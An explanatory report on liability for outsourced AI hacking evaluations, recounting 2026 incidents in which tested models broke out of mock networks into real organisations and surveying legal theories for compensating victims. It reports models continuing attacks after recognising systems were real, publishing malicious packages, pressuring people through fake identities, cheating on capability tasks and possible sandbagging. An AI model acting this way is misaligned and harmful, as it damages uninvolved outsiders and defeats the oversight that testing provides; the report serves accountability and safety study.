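# Who Is Liable When an Outsourced AI Safety Test Goes Wrong

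## How outsourced testing works and what can go wrong

In outsourced AI safety testing, an outside organisation, called the evaluation firm or evaluator, examines an AI model for dangerous abilities, usually before the public can use it. The company that develops the model is called the AI lab. Many of these tests concern hacking. The evaluator builds a mock computer network and tests whether the model can break into the machines there. During 2026, several models under test went beyond the mock network and into the systems of real organisations, and it was unclear whether the lab or the evaluator should pay for the damage.

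The affected organisations have no contract with the lab or the evaluator, and nobody asked them whether the test should go ahead. Operational liability is responsibility for losses that arise from running a test, including losses to these organisations.

### Why labs bring in outside testers

AI labs test their own models, but the usual argument for using outside testers as well is that a company is a poor judge of its own product. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an online workshop in October 2024 at which Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the AI-testing organisation Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Speakers there also wanted safe harbours, which are rules or promises that protect people from legal action if they meet stated conditions, because researchers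 who probe a model for flaws might otherwise face undue liability.

The labs give similar reasons for using outside testers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessors guard against blind spots and against a lab confirming what it already believes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds a more practical reason in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which is that its partners offer a wider range of test scenarios than it could build alone. In 2025, outside testers from the US government found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They combined the flaws with a trick on the model itself to create an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working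 with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

Some outside assessment carries little risk of damage. Besides open-ended testing by independent organisations, OpenAI asks outsiders to review its own methods and subject experts to try a model on realistic tasks from their field. Someone reviewing a lab's results won't break into a server by doing so. OpenAI chose this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, because the experiments needed infrastructure that few organisations outside the big labs have. In such a review, the lab runs the machines and presumably carries most of the operational liability, which is harder to divide in open-ended testing.

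### Dangerous-capability tests and capture-the-flag

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could do serious harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. Labs normally train the models they release to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs and block misuse. These safeguards interfere with a capability test, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. A lab also needs to know what the model could do without safeguards to decide how strong they need to be.

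So labs switch off safeguards to varying degrees. In the tests that Anthropic described in July 2026, the models kept their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring. A "helpful-only" model has even fewer safeguards, because its developer has trained it to answer any request, including harmful ones. Developers also "frequently" give the US government's testing centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency.

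Once the safeguards are off, safety depends much more on the test environment, meaning the computers, network and fictional targets the model interacts with. Anthropic has acknowledged that running without the normal safeguards is safe only if the evaluators contain the test properly.

The standard hacking test is the capture-the-flag exercise, borrowed from the training of human security experts. The evaluator hides a piece of secret information, the flag, on a machine in a mock network. The model receives access to a different machine and a fictional scenario, perhaps that it is an employee of an invented company. It must choose its own method of finding and exploiting weaknesses to reach the flag. Anthropic's first such tests, in February 2025, used a public set of 40 challenges.

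Testers now run larger exercises on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to resemble a real organisation's. A model may take hundreds of steps to work through one. In one scenario, described in its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the evaluator Irregular tested whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company reach sensitive data unnoticed.

These tests are meant to be realistic, but much of their danger comes from that realism. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may appear less capable than it is. For this reason, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models open internet access in the July 2026 tests described in its *Incident Report*. Aggressive testing tries hard to draw out a model's most dangerous capabilities under realistic conditions, and an evaluator who avoids it may get a reassuring result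 that is only weak evidence of safety.

### What each side supplies

The lab usually keeps the model on its own servers and lets the evaluator query it remotely. For a test in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, the finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a second version without guardrails, and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer (METR, 2026). OpenAI also provided a technical setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

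The evaluator typically supplies the scenarios, the test environment and the staff who run it. It has to do a lot of work quickly. Before a release, Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations across the new model and at least one older model for comparison.

Either company can write the prompt, which tells the model what its task is and what is off limits, and either can monitor the test. In the Irregular tests that went wrong, Irregular had built the environment and chosen the fictional target, while Anthropic provided a prompt stating that the model had no internet access. Neither company knew that this was false. Anthropic held transcripts of the runs, and it concluded afterwards that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. When the work is divided this way, it is difficult to identify one party that was running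 the test.

### Contractors, non-profits and governments

Irregular, a company based in Tel Aviv, is a paid contractor that refers to the labs as its customers. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credit for using its models, and says that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline payment.

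METR is one outside tester that takes no fee. According to its account of its funding, it relies mainly on donations, does not accept them from employees of the leading AI companies, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It does, however, use a significant amount of free model access from the labs. The latest evaluation with a lab's cooperation in the list accompanying METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is of Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

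An evaluator that takes no fee may still be bound by contract. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. METR reported that it changed no conclusions because of this review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that was based on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

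The UK's AISI, a government tester, runs its cyber ranges on its own research systems, with its own staff and security monitoring. As a trusted partner of the labs, it can have their classifiers disabled. In the tests of July 2026, AISI put seven models through two ranges in 122 runs. Its American counterpart, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has since changed its name from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it still works through voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. Its standing is a little uncertain. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

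These differences affect who can absorb a loss. A contractor can include the price of risk in its fee, but a non-profit that charges nothing cannot. A claim against a government body may be subject to legal rules that do not apply to companies.

### Harm to an outsider, and a missed danger

A test can go wrong by harming an outsider, for example when a model treats a real company's website as part of the exercise and attacks it. The loss happens during the test, the victim can be identified, and someone who reads the logs should be able to see what the model did.

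A test can also miss a dangerous capability that it should have found. The lab may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak, and a user unknown to both the lab and the evaluator may cause harm months later. That harm is much harder to trace back to a flawed test, particularly because the lab decided to release the model.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain a measurement can be. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these numbers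 robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Nothing suggests that METR missed a danger here, but its judgment relied partly on information from the lab whose model it was testing.

A test can also miss a danger if the model sandbags, which means it deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. This is one reason evaluators ask to see the chain of thought.

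Precautions that protect outsiders from a test can make its results less accurate. After the incidents of 2026, Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). But Irregular says internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, so some of its results may now understate what an attacker could do with the same model.

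### What a failure costs

When a test harms an outsider, somebody first has to find out what happened, repair the affected systems and notify the people concerned. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find the six in which its models had reached real organisations. AISI worked with GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, to remove what a model had left there and notify the users it had contacted.

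The parties may have to pay lawyers to defend a claim, damages if the claim succeeds, and fines if a regulator finds a breach of its rules. They can also lose access to models, or the ability to test them. AISI disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models during the incident, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations for a time. A longer loss of access could be worse for a contractor than a lawsuit, because it has nothing to sell without models to test. The published accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI, Irregular and AISI give no figures for any of these costs.

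Who bears such costs depends on a few legal and insurance concepts. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, where the law imposes a duty of care and the failure causes harm. An indemnity is one contracting party's promise to cover specified losses or claims that fall on the other. A liability cap is a contractual limit on what one party can recover from the other. Liability insurance pays for the policyholder's legal defence and the damages it owes to others, up to a limit and subject to the policy's exceptions. Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that a testing organisation is competent and impartial. All of these matter more if a party is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages a court might award and so has less reason to fear them.

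Little is public about how labs and evaluators have used indemnities, liability caps and insurance. OpenAI has released excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, but they cover publication and confidentiality, and one makes the terms of the agreement confidential. Anthropic and Irregular disclosed no contract terms in their accounts of the 2026 incidents.

Dividing the liability therefore means answering three questions for each arrangement, with incomplete evidence. Who owns the infrastructure the model acts on and can cut its connection to the outside world? Who buys insurance against the damage, if any insurer will sell it? And who could be held liable if an outsider sues, or if a danger the test missed causes harm after release?

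## The 2026 tests that broke into real systems

During 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into the systems of real organisations while taking hacking tests that Irregular had built. Two other tests went wrong that summer without Irregular's involvement. AISI, the UK government tester, ran one in which models acted against real people on the open internet. OpenAI ran the other internally, and its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face case came first and prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The table lists the cases in roughly the order they happened.

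| Test and model | When it happened | Who noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular: early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | September 9 |
| Irregular: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model | April onwards | Anthropic, on July 24 | July 30 |
| Irregular: Google's Gemini | May | Irregular told Google in late July | September 18 |
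| Irregular: Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Early July | Irregular told Meta in late July | First week of August |
| Irregular: an OpenAI model | Not disclosed | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 | August 4 |
| OpenAI's internal test: GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model | July 8 to 13 | OpenAI, on July 19 | July 21 |
| AISI's test: Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | July 25 to 28 | AISI, on July 28 | August 4 |

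### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began its search on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the three affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests in which the prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. The name of its fictional target matched the web domain of a real company. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and broke in through basic security weaknesses. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real,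 but it carried on. In two of those runs, it wrote that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package, which PyPI's security systems removed after about an hour. One of the fifteen belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted, which routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The model used credentials from that machine to get into the company's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year as 2026.

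The third incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic has not named. When the model couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped. That may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most of the runs that Anthropic restarted from different points in the transcript.

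None of the outsiders raised the alarm. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by July 30, and neither had noticed the activity.

Anthropic's first search also missed a case. In August, while compiling transcripts for METR, its staff found more runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has investigated this incident less deeply than the other three and published much less about it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic found no other case as severe. By September, about eight months after the January test, it had notified everyone affected.

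### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI (2026) published its account of the Irregular tests on August 4, six days after Irregular told it of the problem. An OpenAI model had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target, then used credentials it found there to operate the site. Irregular had identified no impact beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way. OpenAI did not name the model or say when the test took place.

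Meta confirmed its own incident in the same week (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that a prerelease version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model used a security flaw to reach a website's information and alter its database. To investigate, Meta's security staff went through over 10,000 records of what the model had done.

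Google was last, confirming in September that Gemini had got into the systems of three companies during tests in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, citing Bloomberg's coverage). This was about seven weeks after Irregular had told the labs and about four months after the tests.

Some of these incidents probably had the same victim. Irregular wrote that the incident with the matching name involved "a few of our customers", and that different models had targeted the domain. OpenAI's model and Claude Opus 4.7 therefore seem to have attacked the same website. If so, models from at least two labs broke into one organisation from the same evaluator's test environment, and anyone assessing the organisation's losses would have to work out which model did what.

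### Where the accounts differ

Anthropic attributed the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and also called it a misconfiguration.

Irregular used the phrase "human oversight" to describe its choice of company name, not the internet connection. It normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but it missed this one because the domain was not widely known. In its August account, Irregular was vaguer about the connection, saying that internet access was "unintentionally made available". Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, was more direct at a Bloomberg event on November 3. According to EconoTimes, he said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and cited time pressures.

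These explanations have different implications for liability. A misunderstanding involves both companies, and suggests that Anthropic and Irregular made different assumptions about the setup. Missing controls in an environment that Irregular built are mainly Irregular's failure. Both explanations could be true. Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings", which fits Anthropic's version. But neither company has published the specifications or messages they exchanged, so outsiders can't tell who had promised to check the connection.

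Irregular and Anthropic also count the problem differently. Irregular maintains that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The matching name explains only one of them, not the PyPI package or the scan of 9,000 targets. It is fair to call the open internet connection one issue, but that description doesn't fit the scenarios well.

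Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and Meta's in early July, so if a single fault caused all the incidents, some of Irregular's environments would have been open to the internet for around six months. Lahav also said that Irregular had corrected the problem "that day", presumably the day it learned of it.

Irregular most likely learned of the fault in its own environment from a client, though the accounts leave this a little unclear. Constantin reported that Irregular told four labs about the breaches in late July. That fits OpenAI's account, but Anthropic wrote that it found its own incidents and then notified Irregular. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. Irregular said it acted after "working with one of our customers on the issue".

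Irregular was also slow to say publicly how many labs were involved. On August 7, Martin reported that the company had declined to say whether the problem affected other clients. Later that month, Irregular wrote that it had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google confirmed its involvement in September.

### Was the model at fault too?

Constantin argued that the Irregular incidents were largely a failure of supplier management, because one misconfigured environment had caused trouble at four labs. Anthropic at first took a similar view. In July, it considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). The models' prompts contained a false statement, and the models treated real systems as part of the simulation.

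By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and for recklessness, meaning that they were willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original transcript, editing what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until it had unambiguous evidence that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

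Anthropic also built a simulated test that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the test was a simulation and the models took harmful actions only after saying so.

In its revised account, Anthropic says the incidents required both an open connection and a model that would misuse it. Anthropic trained the model, so it is harder to blame the evaluator alone. Anthropic still believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic had left such safeguards off for the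 tests.

Irregular argued that the incident with the matching name showed little about any particular model, because the site lacked common security practices and most leading models could easily have exploited it. Its spokesperson said that the incidents did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action". Martin pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" Mythos 5 went to. The individual techniques were mostly basic, but the model was very persistent.

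### What the companies conceded

Anthropic conceded the most, writing in July that careful checks of every internet path before the tests and real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It added that a prompt acknowledging the internet connection might have changed how the models behaved. Its prompts also hadn't said which systems were in scope. Irregular noted that, in the scenario with the matching name, the instructions did give the internal addresses of the intended target. Both statements can be true, because a model can be given the right addresses without being told not to look elsewhere.

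Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and said in the same sentence that many factors had contributed. It presented this as part of a blameless postmortem, the engineering practice of reviewing a failure without assigning fault, although the quoted words sound like an admission of liability.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, states that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. A company-wide security effort that began in April had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it usually ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since asked outside testers that use models with reduced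 cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

Irregular conceded that it needs to recheck its scenarios before each run, because people constantly register new domains and one may match a fictional company. It also accepted that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind. In its defence, it said that models strayed in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security tools help little, because a hacking test is full of activity that looks like an attack. This reasonably explains why nobody spotted the break-ins as they happened, but is a weaker explanation of why the connection stayed open, since someone could have checked it before any model ran.

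OpenAI was more guarded. It promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and incident notification with outside testers, but didn't identify anything it should have done differently in Irregular's tests.

### The UK government's test

In AISI's test, the internet connection was deliberate. AISI found that models took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

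In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. It used several invented online identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm. But it acknowledged that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that no technical barrier would have stopped them if people had not been vigilant.

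GPT-5.6 Sol also reused an access token that another lab's model had left in public view, according to OpenAI. A loss caused this way would be hard to attribute to either lab.

AISI noticed its problem much faster than anyone noticed Irregular's. The activity began on July 25, and AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems on the morning of July 28. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI told OpenAI on August 3 and published its account the next day.

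AISI was also fairly frank about its own failings. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. Its alert came from general security monitoring because it had no real-time monitoring of the test itself. It had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs an error in the prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the intended scope. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is. AISI had resumed most of its testing by October 1, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

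Anthropic attributed the Irregular incidents partly to a false statement that the models had no internet access. AISI meant the models in its test to have access, so such a statement cannot fully explain the break-ins. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated versions of AISI's test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

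### OpenAI's own test and Hugging Face

OpenAI, not a contractor, ran the test that reached Hugging Face. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model in its own environment, which was meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog program. OpenAI hosted its own copy to give models controlled access to software packages.

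The models were looking for material that would help them solve their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might have it. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of its live systems. OpenAI reported that the models ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into one other service.

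Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI first detected suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and informed the company.

OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw models reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking test. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage on July 4, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of a copy of Artifactory. OpenAI took that copy offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed hacking tests on July 7. The models were back on the internet on July 8. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

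OpenAI controlled the models, the environment and the monitoring in this case, and its models still did serious damage to another company. This suggests that labs can't protect outsiders simply by running every test themselves. Who should pay is a simpler question here because there is no outside evaluator to share the loss, although JFrog's software was part of the cause.

### What is still not public

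METR is conducting an independent investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. Under their agreement, METR can see a wide range of transcripts, and Anthropic employees can share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks and could be extended, but METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. In October it published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but that was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. AISI has also said that it intends to have METR review its incident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, assessed how the models behaved in the Hugging Face case and planned to publish their own report.

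Irregular's promised white paper on safe testing doesn't appear to be out either. It had no publication date when EconoTimes covered it on November 3.

None of the four labs has published its contract with Irregular. In their accounts, the companies mention no compensation for the organisations that Irregular's tests harmed, and no claims from those organisations. In August, Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any affected organisation was considering legal action, and whether law enforcement had contacted the companies about possible computer misuse offences, but none of them answered. The companies have not named the affected organisations, so it is difficult for anyone else to ask them.

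## Three views of who should bear the loss

The companies' accounts of the 2026 incidents mention no claims for compensation, so the argument over who should pay has mostly been about principle. Some think the lab should pay, because it creates the risk, profits from the model and can afford the loss. One could also argue that the evaluator should be responsible for the tests it builds and runs, as other professionals are for their work. Others worry that legal risk will drive evaluators away, and want to protect them from it.

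Few of these people were writing about accidents during tests. Most were writing about AI products that the public already uses, or about auditors who certify such products. Their arguments need some adapting to fit a case in which one company's model, running in another company's test environment, breaks into a third company's systems.

### The lab should pay

After the incidents became public, members of Congress questioned the labs. In a letter to Anthropic dated August 10 (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), 22 members of the House of Representatives asked about "any potential negligence on the part of Anthropic" and called for a full congressional investigation, including into the company's "culpability". Some of their 17 questions implied that Anthropic should have overseen Irregular's work. They asked whether Anthropic had verified the integrity of its partner's environment, why Irregular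 had not detected the break-ins, and whether Anthropic had helped design or review Irregular's monitoring.

Three days earlier, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester had written to Meta (Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester, 2026). She attributed the open internet connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular, but addressed all her questions to Meta. She asked which isolation standards applied to the test environment, who at Meta can approve running a model with fewer refusals, and how Meta helps an organisation whose systems its models have entered. She called misconfigurations with such partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and wanted federal standards for testing and containment.

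Neither letter addresses who should compensate the victims. The signatories expect the lab to explain what happened in its contractor's environment, but that doesn't mean they expect it to pay for all the losses.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, came closer to that. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) reports that Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that those who create the technology should be "liable for what they build and generate". He was arguing against the liability shields that he said the leading labs wanted. By Uren's account, he considers the hacking incidents closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. Because this argument is based on carelessness, it could also apply to a careless evaluator.

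Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the fullest case for making labs pay. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he favours strict liability, under which the victim has to show that the defendant's activity caused the harm but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. He argues that people who have no dealings with a lab lack the leverage of its customers, who can switch to a competitor or demand compensation if a product is bad. The lab keeps the revenue while these outsiders carry part of the cost, so it will tend to spend too little on protecting them. If the lab has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents.

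The outsiders in a hacking test fit this description unusually well. They bought nothing from the lab, and some of them didn't know that its model had attacked them.

Weil argues that negligence law is too weak for this purpose because courts ask narrow questions. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer for everyone else. He expects courts to ask whether an AI lab followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of model at all. In a case about a test, a court might ask whether somebody had checked the network connection without asking whether the lab should have run a model without its usual classifiers in an environment that another company had built.

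He adds that strict liability doesn't require experts to agree in advance about how dangerous AI is, because a court assigns the cost after someone has suffered a loss. Regulators need some agreement before they can write rules.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University who advises an insurer, supports strict liability too. In an interview for Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, she compared AI to a tiger, whose owner is liable if it escapes and bites someone, however careful the owner was. She conceded that her approach is "not popular right now", and she expects the law to move towards negligence as AI gains safety features comparable to seat belts and airbags.

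The tiger comparison helps less when the owner has handed the animal to a trainer who leaves the gate open. Lior says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that the leading labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. An evaluator that builds a faulty test environment arguably belongs with those companies, so she might assign it a share too.

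*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) is unusual in covering tests explicitly. US law already imposes strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains even if everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wants advanced AI to be treated as ultrahazardous too and considers OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face a perfect example. Under his proposal, the company that hosts a model and the company that uses it might be jointly and severally liable for harm from testing it, so the victim could recover the full amount from either.

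In most outsourced tests, the lab hosts the model and the evaluator uses it. Porcaro's rule would therefore spare the injured outsider from working out who was at fault, but the lab and the evaluator would still have to divide the loss between themselves. He admits that a court might not accept the rule, because judges have traditionally reserved this category for activities that risk physical harm, and most of the damage here is to data.

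#### How two state bills would apply to a test

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make the lab liable when its model wrongfully harms someone and nobody else is to blame. His example is a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities, and hides what it did. The user didn't want this and couldn't have detected it. The victims might lose a lawsuit under current law because they cannot identify a specific precaution that the lab failed to take. The bill would require the lab to pay them.

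The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) contains a similar rule. The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The company that trained such a model would be strictly liable to a non-user if two conditions hold:

- The model's conduct caused the injury, and would have amounted to negligence, an intentional civil wrong or a crime if an adult human had done it.
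- Neither the user nor any intermediary that fine-tuned, scaffolded or otherwise modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

The bill was in committee in January 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, and had not become law.

The second condition could easily let a lab escape strict liability for a test accident. An evaluator that has a model break into computers is presumably a user, or an intermediary that scaffolds the model by giving it tools and an environment. The evaluator could probably anticipate that the model might attack the wrong computer, especially after July 2026. If so, the strict rule would not apply and the outsider would have to prove negligence. The same might happen when the lab writes the prompt, as Anthropic did for Irregular's tests, because the lab may then count as a user of its own model.

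The bill also gives the lab a defence if its model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. That defence looks doubtful for Mythos 5 and the malicious package. Anthropic itself wrote that a human participant would probably have realised, from the effort needed to publish the package, that the exercise had become real. In one case, the model tried to obtain money for a phone number so that it could get an email address and open an account with the package registry.

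Both bills seem aimed at products in ordinary use. A legislature that wanted labs to pay for test accidents would probably have to say so directly.

#### Whether the lab can afford it

The labs are also much richer than their evaluators. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing can pay insurance premiums in proportion to the risks it creates. He wants the law to require labs to carry liability insurance. An insurer would lose money if it misjudged a lab, so it would have good reason to examine the lab closely, and it could make cover conditional on fixing problems. He expects insurers to encourage precautions such as stronger containment during evaluations.

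Weil points out that the largest harms AI might cause would far exceed what an AI company is worth, so the labs are also judgment-proof against a catastrophe. For losses on that scale, he suggests that every leading lab should owe a share, as US nuclear operators do after an accident at any licensed reactor. The government could also cover part of the loss. The 2026 break-ins presumably caused far smaller losses, which a lab could probably have paid easily.

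Weil would also have courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a lab's practices nearly caused a catastrophe, and base the amount on how bad the catastrophe would have been. A break-in during a hacking test might qualify if it showed that the same failure could have let a model into a hospital or a power grid. The lab could then owe far more than the victim lost, and would have more reason to pass some of the cost on to the evaluator.

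#### The objection about benefits to other people

A common objection to strict liability is that it makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, even though the company earns only some of the benefit it creates. The company may then do too little of something worthwhile, such as safety testing, where much of the benefit goes to the public. In an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for governing AI development, partly because it is more sensitive to benefits that spread beyond the company.

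Other critics worry more about the technology industry as a whole. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* credits software with most of America's recent innovation and growth, and warns that tort liability, meaning liability for civil wrongs, could bring this "to a dramatic halt". *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) rejects across-the-board strict liability for AI, though it grants that many AI harms seem at first to fit other legal theories poorly. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that he doesn't expect US courts to hold AI developers strictly liable for now, as long as judges think the technology benefits society. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

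Weil replies that people overstate the threat to innovation. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still have very strong reasons to invest in it even if they have to pay for the harm it does. He compares this to charging an electricity producer for its pollution, which few people regard as an attack on electricity.

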